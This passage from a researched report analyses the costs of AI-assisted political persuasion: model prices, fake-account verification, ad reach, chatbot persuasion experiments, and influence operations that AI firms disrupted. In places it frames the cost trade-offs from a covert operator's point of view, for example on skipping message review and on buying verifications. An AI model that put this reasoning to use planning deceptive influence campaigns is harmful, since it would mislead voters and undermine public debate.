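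Campaigns mostly avoided the $440,000 cost by preparing a handful of versions, so it would be misleading to call the difference between that and $10,000 a saving. An operator who switches from a generic message to a million tailored ones spends up to $10,000 more than before, and has to decide whether the extra persuasion is worth it.

The larger decision is whether to check the messages. Musser notes that networks of Twitter accounts had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal, an obvious sign that a model was writing for them. Skipping the check saves about 19 cents per post in the example. If one unchecked post in 1,000 exposed an account, checking would be worthwhile only if losing that account cost the operator more than about $190. A new account is worth far less than that, but one with followers gained over years might be worth more, and the loss is greater if one mistake leads investigators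 to a whole network.

### What the model costs now

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4 output when Musser wrote. GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Its predecessor cost $1 and $6 in June (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*), so the price fell at least tenfold in three months. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and DeepSeek sell small models at similar prices.

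If GPT-6 Luna reads 500 tokens of instructions and personal details and then writes a 40-token post, the cost is $0.00007, or $70 for a million different posts. The haulage company could write to all 10,000 residents on its list for 70 cents. A conversation like those in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, with about 600 words from the chatbot over seven turns, would cost roughly a tenth of a cent, including rereading the conversation at every turn. With the larger GPT-6 Sol, the same conversation would cost about two cents.

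Researchers disagree about how fast AI prices are falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches that score and slows to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five- to tenfold a year.

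*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices adjusted for quality fell much more slowly, roughly halving each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, use so many more tokens. The findings differ partly because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas Zhu built an index of posted prices across the market. An operator can choose the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman and Bye's measure fits this case better. A short political message also needs little reasoning, and even if the model wrote ten times as many tokens, the conversation would cost only about half a cent.

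Further cuts in the price of inference mainly help operators who don't check every post. For an operator who does, the 20-cent post in Musser's example would still cost about 18 cents if inference were free. If every post were also usable, it would cost about 9 cents, because someone would still have to read it.

### Personal data

The price operators pay for personal data is poorly documented. Holt mentions that Project Lakhta bought social media analytics but doesn't give the price. Some useful data is free because people discuss their politics in public. An operator may not need much data, since a single characteristic was enough in Tappin and colleagues' experiment.

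Detailed profiles could easily cost more than the posts. Even at one cent each, a million profiles would cost $10,000, more than 100 times the $70 for the posts. In return, the operator could expect a gain of about 0.43 points, the figure Hackenburg and colleagues reported. Cheap inference is therefore little reason to buy expensive data.

### Accounts

Most platforms verify a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors sell these verifications for fake accounts, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind the index, covers 197 countries.

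Average prices differed widely between countries in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Where the account is registered | Average price of a verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The price of a verification also varies by platform, averaging about $0.10 worldwide for X or Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

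Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). That is fair for an operator who needs a few hundred accounts, but even these accounts now cost more than the messages they send. If an American account sends 100 messages before the platform removes it, verification costs about a quarter of a cent per message, nearly 40 times the cost of writing it. If a WhatsApp account reaches 50 people before removal, verification costs two cents per person, about 20 times the cost of the conversation.

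A working account also costs more than these averages suggest. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another.

Paying for a verification gets an operator only an empty account, which strangers have little reason to trust. Musser points out that maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than producing the content. Prices for established accounts support this. A seller described in DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* asked between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts with a trusted status. An influence operation would not use these accounts to talk to people, but their prices show how much more buyers will pay for an account with a reputation.

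### Could agents make accounts cheaper?

An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software as a person would. Agents are no longer expensive. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* recommends even the small Luna model for such work. Agents would mainly save labour. An agent could keep a persona consistent, answer replies and report results to a manager, tasks that made up much of the daily work at an organisation like the IRA. Some of this is already happening. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

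Agents can do much less to lower the price of verification. Sellers already create accounts automatically and in bulk, so there is little labour left to remove. Most of the remaining cost is hardware, such as SIM cards and large banks of phones. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification, which better software does not change.

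Agents might even push up the price of phone verification by letting operators run more accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers think influence operations caused the extra demand, because both apps show an account's phone number, so operators need local ones. They found no such link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. We can't tell from prices who was buying, but the increases suggest that the supply of local numbers is limited.

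Reputation also takes time to build. An agent can run an account for a year at very little cost, but the operator still has to wait a year, and the platform may remove the account before it becomes useful.

### Losses when an operation is exposed

Exposure can cost an operator its accounts, its followers and its anonymity. AI makes it cheap to replace the text, but not the followers.

These losses do not always reduce spending. On 16 February 2018 a US grand jury indicted 13 Russians and three companies, including the IRA. Project Lakhta had planned to spend about $1.7 million worldwide that month. According to Holt, its monthly budget grew to more than $1.75 million for April and more than $1.9 million for June. The backers evidently did not see public criminal charges as a reason to stop. A private firm that depends on clients' trust could suffer much more from the same publicity.

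### Reach

The remaining cost is getting real people's attention. Fake engagement is cheap, at about $10 for 90,000 views or 200 comments, according to research cited by the University of Cambridge. It may make a post look popular or help get it promoted by a platform's algorithm, but it doesn't add readers whom the post could persuade.

Reaching real readers costs more. Acronym's 2020 campaign cost about $5 per voter, or 0.7 cents each time an ad appeared. In El Fraihi and colleagues' field test, the cheapest ad for young adults cost €0.10 per engagement. Starting a political conversation with a stranger would probably cost more, since it requires more of the stranger than a like does.

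The table puts these prices beside the cost of the text. They come from different years and countries, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Short tailored post, unchecked | $0.00007 |
| Seven-turn conversation, unchecked | $0.001 |
| One appearance of an advertisement | $0.007 |
| Human check of one post, at Musser's wages | $0.09 |
| One engagement with an advertisement | €0.10 |
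| Verification of one American account | $0.26 |

Operators can also get free reach when people share their posts, but tailoring makes sharing less likely. A message about the last bus leaving before a nurse's shift ends gives most other people no reason to pass it on. A good generic message can spread well beyond its first recipients, while an operator with a million tailored messages has to reach a million people separately. Agents don't solve this problem, because the extra messages they send would compete for people's limited attention.

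Reach is now the main cost of persuading people individually, unless the operator checks every message, in which case human labour still costs about as much as reach. If an operator pays ten cents for the engagement that starts each conversation, halving that price would save about five cents per person, while making the model free would save a tenth of a cent.

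## What does it cost to change one mind, and how much does personalization lower it?

Most contacts change nobody's mind, so each persuaded person costs far more than each contact. In the study that followed participants for five weeks, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per net persuaded person at $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements. The study came out as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published range as $48 to $75, so the estimates hardly changed.

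These numbers seem to favor chatbots, but the ranking depends on the assumed field discount, the share of a survey effect that survives in ordinary life. An equally defensible assumption reverses the ranking. Personalization affects the result much less than the field discount does.

### Two experiments with forced exposure

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and tried to persuade them that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. One group watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students who did well at school but could not afford college. Two other groups talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself to one group as an AI and to the other as a fellow participant. The researchers based Claude's instructions largely on training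 materials from earlier canvassing experiments.

The video and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The chatbot was no more persuasive when it pretended to be human.

The second experiment, with 5,267 people, was closer to real campaigning. The researchers replaced the long video with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added two issues, transgender people's access to restrooms and the federal minimum wage. Advertisements and chatbots again persuaded nearly the same share of people, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points and a standard error of 1 percentage point, though the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale. The two experiments had 10,417 participants in total, which is consistent with the 5,150 Hedrih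 reports for the first experiment but not with the 5,198 in the body of the preprint.

The cost estimates use the 5-point effect, or one net persuaded person per twenty conversations, which is sensible for an operator who needs opinions to last. That is about 38% of the immediate 13-point effect, similar to the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining a month after conversations with GPT-4o. If an operator only needed people to be persuaded on the day, the 13-point effect would apply and the $74 estimate would fall to about $28.

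Chen and colleagues call the result a cost per vote, but they measured support for a policy, which is usually easier to change than a vote. Kalla and Broockman estimated an average effect of zero in general elections, but they also describe a US Senate race in which well-targeted canvassing produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. Five votes per 100 is therefore possible in favorable conditions, but too high to assume by default for a presidential race.

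### What it costs to start a conversation

Talking to a chatbot is voluntary, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, ran similar ones offering $1 for a conversation, and priced recruitment through Prolific.

| Recruitment method | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per net persuaded person |
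|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisements, no payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisements offering $1 | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

For the unpaid advertisements, $199.74 divided by 55 is $3.63. Running the model added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68, and dividing that by 0.05 gives $73.60. The same steps produce the other two figures. The paid version's spending was $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards.

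Offering gift cards cut the advertising cost per conversation from $3.63 to 94 cents, although the gift cards themselves used up most of the saving.

These figures generously count a single message from the user as a conversation. Only 73 of the 102 people in the paid campaign wrote a second message. Counting only those 73 raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per persuaded person, which removes the advantage over unpaid recruitment. The median participant in the experiments took four turns, so someone who typed a single line on Facebook did not receive the treatment that produced the 5-point effect. The samples are also small. With 55 conversations, chance could easily have moved the cost by 25% in either direction.

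Cheaper models have barely lowered the cost per persuaded person. The inference that cost 5 cents in early 2025 would now cost closer to a tenth of a cent, which brings the cost per persuaded person from $74 to $73.

### What an advertisement's effect is worth outside a survey

Participants in the experiments had to watch the video and were told to pay close attention. Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate how much of the effect would remain if the video were shown as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median estimate among the 12 who replied was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

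Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer. Their calculation has three steps:

- The lasting effect is 5 points × 1% = 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000.
- An advertisement costs $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view.
- The cost per net persuaded person is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

With the median answer instead, the lasting effect is 0.7 points and the cost falls to $0.05 ÷ 0.007, or about $7, which is less than a sixth of the cost of the cheapest chatbot method. With these inputs, the cost is $1 divided by the field discount, so advertisements become cheaper than the $74 chatbot conversations once they keep 1.4% of their survey effect, and cheaper than the $48 ones at 2.1%.

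The price of $50 per 1,000 views was also pessimistic. It came from practitioners who had bought advertisements during the 2024 election, when campaigns were competing for the same space. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded person even if only 1% of their effect remained.

Chen and colleagues say they chose 1% because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They also describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, and 1% makes sense for that purpose. They wanted to know whether chatbots are a bigger threat than ordinary campaigning. If chatbots cost half to three quarters as much under assumptions this favorable to them, their true advantage is probably smaller or absent. But the paper also calls the resulting 0.05-point effect a "best guess", and the lowest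 of twelve answers is not a good basis for one.

The 14% is also a guess, and it is probably too high in some settings. The Acronym campaign that Aggarwal and colleagues studied spent about $5 per voter, or around $1,400 for each of the roughly 3,600 net votes implied by its estimated turnout effects. That was a presidential race, though, and a little-known policy question should be much cheaper to influence. The field discount for advertisements also applies to an effect that Chen and colleagues measured with a three-minute video, since they did not follow up with the people who saw shorter videos.

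### How much of a chatbot's effect survives?

For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues assumed 100% of the survey effect would remain. They acknowledge this could be too high, because participants from Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than those from Meta.

There is a good argument for treating the two methods differently. An advertisement loses much of its effect because people look away, while somebody who clicks on an invitation and types a reply is paying attention. The $3.68 already includes the cost of getting that attention, so applying the advertisement's discount to the chatbot would partly double-count inattention.

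However, a chatbot conversation costs about 74 times as much as an advertisement view, and the two had similar effects in the surveys. The chatbot is therefore cheaper per mind changed only if the share of its effect that carries over to ordinary life is at least 74 times the share for advertisements. Chen and colleagues assumed it was 100 times. If advertisements keep 14% of their effect, the chatbot would have to be about ten times as persuasive in ordinary life as in a survey.

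The best evidence on this assumption comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. During the experiment's final survey, some participants whose assistant had not been trying to influence them had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about universal basic income. It moved a net 21 people in every 100 towards the chatbot's side on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks with an assistant that argued covertly moved only one in 100, an estimate not distinguishable from zero. On a more precise index of three questions, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about 9% as large as that of the single conversation.

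That 9% is low partly because much of the covert group never heard the argument. The researchers estimate that for people who did hear it, the effect was about 19% of the survey conversation's. For those who had an opportunity for such a conversation within a day of the final survey, the figure was about 40%, though the researchers caution against reading this subgroup result as causal.

These percentages partly reflect differences between the two treatments, not just the move from a survey to the field. The covert assistant mentioned basic income in passing, in a median of 54 words per conversation, while the survey chatbot wrote 212 words on the subject. An operator who uses an advertisement to invite people to discuss a named issue would get conversations more like the survey's, and would probably keep more than 19% of the effect. Still, the experiment suggests that assuming 100% is optimistic.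 The cost per persuaded person rises from $74 to $184 if 40% of the effect remains, and to about $390 if 19% remains.

People's attitudes to AI could also affect the cost of recruitment. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Respondents judged contact less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy if it aimed to persuade them or if it came from a chatbot instead of a person. But a persuasive aim clearly reduced their willingness to take part only in Britain, and the use of AI did not clearly reduce it in either country. A covert operator can also hide both the persuasive aim and the use of AI.

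### How many people can each method reach?

A low cost per persuaded person is of limited use if the method can reach only a small number of people. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so an operator who reached all of them would gain only 5,500 net votes under Chen and colleagues' assumptions.

Meta has a far larger audience, but few of its users respond. The paid advertisements reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations with at least two messages from the user, a rate of 0.9%. If the advertisements reached 130 million American adults, about half the total, that rate would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes, at a cost of roughly $4.2 million. Chen and colleagues think 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university ran the advertisements, and people respond more readily to universities than to other organizations.

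YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people. That would gain 21,000 votes if 1% of the survey effect remains and 294,000 if 14% does. At 1%, the two methods gain almost the same number of votes per person reached, because the chatbot moves a few people by 5 points each and the advertisement moves everyone it reaches by 0.05 points.

Better models are unlikely to fix the low response rate. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news when AI is widely used. Even if a model writes a better invitation, not many more people will want to discuss tuition fees with a stranger.

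### When does tailoring pay for itself?

Personalization changes two numbers in these calculations, since it adds a cost to each contact and makes each contact somewhat more persuasive. Let *c* be the cost of a contact, *e* the share of contacted people it persuades, *k* the extra cost of tailoring it and *g* the proportional gain in persuasion. A generic campaign pays c/e per net persuaded person. A tailored one pays

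**(c + k) / (e(1 + g))**

Tailoring lowers the cost if this is less than c/e. Multiplying both sides by e(1 + g) gives c + k < c(1 + g), which simplifies to

**k < gc**

An operator should therefore tailor a message when tailoring it costs less than the gain multiplied by the cost of the contact. More expensive contacts justify more spending on tailoring. This rule doesn't depend on the effect *e*, so the field discount doesn't change the choice, provided it shrinks tailored and generic effects in the same proportion.

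In the large political experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points to the roughly 8.3 points gained by a model with the simplest instructions, so *g* is roughly 5%. If tailoring costs almost nothing, the cost per net persuaded person falls from $74 to about $70 ($73.60 ÷ 1.05), with a range of $68 to $72 based on the 95% interval for the gain.

Applying one study's gain to another study's cost gives an illustration rather than an estimate. The gain was measured in British participants' average opinions immediately after a conversation, while the $74 combines American recruitment costs with the share of people who supported a policy five weeks later. No study has measured both in the same campaign.

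The table shows the most an operator could spend on tailoring one contact before it stopped paying for itself.

| Gain from tailoring | Conversation costing $3.68 | Advertisement view costing 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 cents | 0.25 cents |
| 25% | 92 cents | 1.25 cents |
| 80% | $2.94 | 4 cents |

With a 5% gain, tailoring a message is worthwhile for both a conversation and an advertisement view, because a short post costs less than a hundredth of a cent to generate. Buying a profile for one cent would easily pay for itself in a conversation, but would cost four times too much for an advertisement view. Paying someone nine cents to check a short tailored post would make sense only for the conversation, and checking all 600 words of a chatbot's side could use up the entire 18 cents. YouTube advertisements are also videos, which cost more to vary than text.

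Tailoring the invitation instead of the argument could lower *c* by getting more people to respond. But the operator must tailor it for everyone who sees it, and only about one in 80 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement started a conversation. Meta charged about 1.2 cents for each person reached, so tailoring that raised responses by 5% would be worth at most 0.06 cents per person reached. Generated text costs less than that, but even a one-cent profile would cost far more than it is worth.

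### Which assumptions change the cost most?

The next table combines different gains from tailoring with different field discounts. It assumes that the lasting survey effect is 5 points and that tailoring is free. For illustration, it applies the same gains to conversations and advertisements.

| Method and share of effect remaining | No gain | 5% gain | 25% gain | 80% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
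| Conversation, 100% | $74 | $70 | $59 | $41 |
| Conversation, 14% | $526 | $501 | $421 | $292 |
| Conversation, 1% | $7,360 | $7,010 | $5,890 | $4,090 |
| Advertisement, 100% | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Advertisement, 14% | $7.14 | $6.80 | $5.71 | $3.97 |
| Advertisement, 1% | $100 | $95 | $80 | $56 |

An 80% gain is deliberately extreme. It is slightly above the best case in Tappin and colleagues' experiment with video advertisements, and no experiment has established a gain that large for conversations. The 81.2% from the debate experiment is a change in odds, so it doesn't belong in this formula. Even an 80% gain cuts the cost by less than half, while changing the field discount from 1% to 14% cuts it by 93%.

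The choice of method can matter just as much. A generic advertisement costs $7 per persuaded person if it keeps 14% of its effect, while a conversation still costs $41 if it keeps all of its effect and gains 80% from tailoring. An operator would therefore learn more from a field experiment that measured the discount than from another comparison of tailored and generic messages.

### Why tailoring can be worth buying and still change little

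Tailoring can be worth its price without making a campaign much cheaper. When tailoring is nearly free, even a tiny gain in persuasion justifies it. But a 5% gain lowers the cost of changing one mind by at most 4.8%, even if the tailoring costs nothing.

Suppose the haulage company has $10,000 to spend on conversations about the driving charge, at $3.68 each. It can hold about 2,700 of them and persuade 136 people. With free tailoring, it would persuade 143. The seven extra people are worth having, but the gain is unlikely to determine whether the campaign goes ahead.

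Several other changes would save an influence operation more than personalization would. Either halving the cost of recruitment or doubling the persuasive effect would lower the cost per persuaded person from $74 to $37. Newer models have already achieved part of that increase in persuasion. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, chatbots from 2025 raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points immediately, compared with about 13 points in the older experiment. If the same share of the effect lasted, the cost per persuaded person would be about $47 without any personal data.

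Letting the model write at full length and speed also appears to increase persuasion about ten times as much as personalization does. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with champion debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. Restricting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points, which made it as persuasive as coached debaters. The longer replies cost a fraction of a cent.

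Replacing human labour also saves more than tailoring does. Conversations in that study lasted a median of 14 minutes. At the wages Musser found for influence operations, a person handling one conversation at a time would add between 33 cents and $2.22 to the cost of each. Using the model removes nearly all of that cost, whether or not it has information about the recipient.

Reach varies even more than these factors. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. If a message spreads to ten times as many people at no extra cost, and those people are as easy to persuade, the cost per persuaded person falls by 90%. Tailoring would have to make the message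 ten times as persuasive to achieve the same reduction.

In the figures for conversations, tailoring lowers the cost of persuading one person from $74 to $70. Free tailoring therefore changes the decision to run a campaign only for an operator who values a persuaded person at between $70 and $74. An operator who values one at $100 would run the campaign without tailoring, and an operator who values one at $20 would not run it even with tailoring.

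## What have operators done with cheap tailoring so far?

If tailoring adds only a few percent to persuasion, operators have little reason to use any but the cheapest forms. The operations exposed in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that expectation. Operators used AI to produce more material and adapt it to countries or broad groups, and only one clear case involves AI discussing politics with individual people.

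Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, which described nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic disrupted them between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Different versions for different countries

LKM, a French digital advertising agency, used Claude to run about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on them. LKM's system often rewrote a real journalist's story for a particular country and political leaning, sometimes producing opposite versions of the same story. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each in a tone meant for its region.

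Anthropic suspects that customers with a stake in that conflict paid for some of the work, but it could not identify them. Only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about Congo, although the network's Congo page was its most popular account for a time. Most of the content drew little visible engagement. But even at ten cents per article, LKM would have spent less than $900 to generate them all, so it lost little money on the unpopular ones.

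OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a smaller effort, in which operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel critical of Ukraine, and another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. Of the 36 institute articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of other people's work.

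OpenAI did not say who had commissioned the campaign. The institute disputed press coverage of the case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic had a much better way to reach people, an FM station called Radio Lengo Songo. Its operator, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write stories for the station. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have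 taken over in 2023. The stories favored Russia and attacked France, and most looked like the work of a local journalist. But every listener heard the same bulletin, so the stories were tailored only to the country as a whole.

### Profiles of 222 constituencies

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform to target parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia. The platform combined census and election data with millions of voter records to profile all 222 constituencies and look for tensions over race, religion and royalty. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse.

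BBS sold access to the platform as influence-as-a-service, but Anthropic did not name a paying client. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, which does not show that the prime minister asked for them. BBS also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

A constituency is still a large audience. Malaysia had about 21 million registered voters at its 2022 election, or roughly 95,000 per constituency. The voter records could have supported much finer targeting, but Anthropic gives no examples of messages written for a specific constituency, so the case is better evidence of profiling than of personalization. The millions of views that the platform's dashboard showed for one official's account are also weak evidence of success, because the platform existed partly to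 generate fake views.

### Messages for groups

Tailoring to a group can be as simple as choosing plain words. One person in rural Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator wanted the text to be simple enough for villagers with limited literacy and planned to turn it into videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

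Another operator sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. Anthropic believes this person worked for or on behalf of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The operator also had Claude write posts for what were probably fake personas, some supporting the Iranian government and others opposing it. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

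Some operators tailored the persona delivering the argument instead of the argument itself. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. Tailoring a persona is cheaper than tailoring messages to each reader, because one persona can reach thousands of people.

Operators can also use cheap variation to make messages look like the spontaneous views of many people, rather than to tailor them to readers. An operator in Kenya did this by having Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operator used the same method to advertise retail brands. Counting different messages can therefore greatly overstate how much tailoring an operation does.

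### Conversations with individuals

Anthropic linked the one clear case of individual persuasion to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. It found that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets belonging to the movement's political front. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize that AI was involved.

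The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They used about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people.

This operation had an advantage over the chatbot experiments because the contacts already knew the activist. The operators did not have to attract their attention or spend months earning their trust. But the operation was small. If the operators talked to 100 people, and each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured in their survey experiment, they would have changed about five minds. A trusted acquaintance might be several times as persuasive as an unfamiliar chatbot, but the total would still be a few dozen people at most. The operators also didn't always tailor their messages, and sent one invented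 news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

A China-based operation used equally close tailoring to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was probably a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude helped pick out people under financial stress or separated from their families, drafted messages to them in the regional Arabic dialect and translated their replies. The operator spoke no Arabic but evidently thought that dialect mattered. The aim, however, was to buy information from a few people, which is closer to espionage than to changing public opinion.

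Other cases came close to individual persuasion. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled individual files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached anyone. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 tried to build relationships with people before introducing political messages, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It had about 300 accounts and pages, and 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them.

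The documented total for individually tailored political persuasion is therefore in the dozens of people, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

Agents could in principle hold such conversations with far more people. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 2026) reports that operators used Chinese open-weight models to run hundreds of agents. According to unnamed US officials and security researchers, the agents handled every stage of a campaign, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their posts. The officials attributed two campaigns to the Iranian and Chinese states and two to Israeli companies.

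*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a syndicated version of the article, describes one of the Israeli campaigns in more detail. A US security official said that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, had used agents to create thousands of accounts, which replied to posts and comments about Israel's coming election. The accounts posted content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The article does not name a client. Replies like these could be personalized without a profile, but the article calls the campaigns crude and gives no evidence that the replies persuaded anyone.

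The Iranian campaign may also have been less automated than the article suggests. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers, which closely matches a network that Meta removed in August 2026. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* reports that this network had about 79,400 followers. If they are the same network, it had only 35 accounts on Meta's platforms (four on Facebook and 31 on Instagram), few enough for a small team to run by hand. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the operators used AI for some of the content, including memes. But Meta called such experiments with AI technically significant, so the officials may have known more about the automation than the company published.

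### What GoLaxy advertised and what it was shown to run

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe the most ambitious system for individual tailoring. According to Lawfare's summary of *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a podcast discussion of the files (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), the company's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates durable fake personas. If the system works as described, it could tailor messages to individuals across a whole population, as the Iranian exiles did for dozens of people.

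There is much less evidence that anyone has used it this way. The podcast also covered operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) said that GoLaxy seemed to be using generative AI for influence operations in both places. But in *Cheap Tricks*, an assessment for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) wrote that they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one in the documents.

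The dates are another reason for caution. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connected GoLaxy's public platform to the AI model DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. The protests and the election both happened before then, so GoLaxy used older tools for anything it did in those cases. Internal documents are better evidence than a sales brochure, but they can still describe plans or exaggerate results. BBS called its Malaysian platform "military-grade", and Cambridge Analytica made similar boasts a decade earlier.

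### Which operations reached real audiences?

The operations with the widest reach hardly tailored their content to their readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two of them.

The first, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, was a Russian operation in Latin America. It controlled a supposed research center whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The evidence suggested a connection to Politology, the organization that Anthropic linked to the radio operation in Bangui.

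The operators said that in May 2026 they posed as a regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted the reaction of a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the six-category Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

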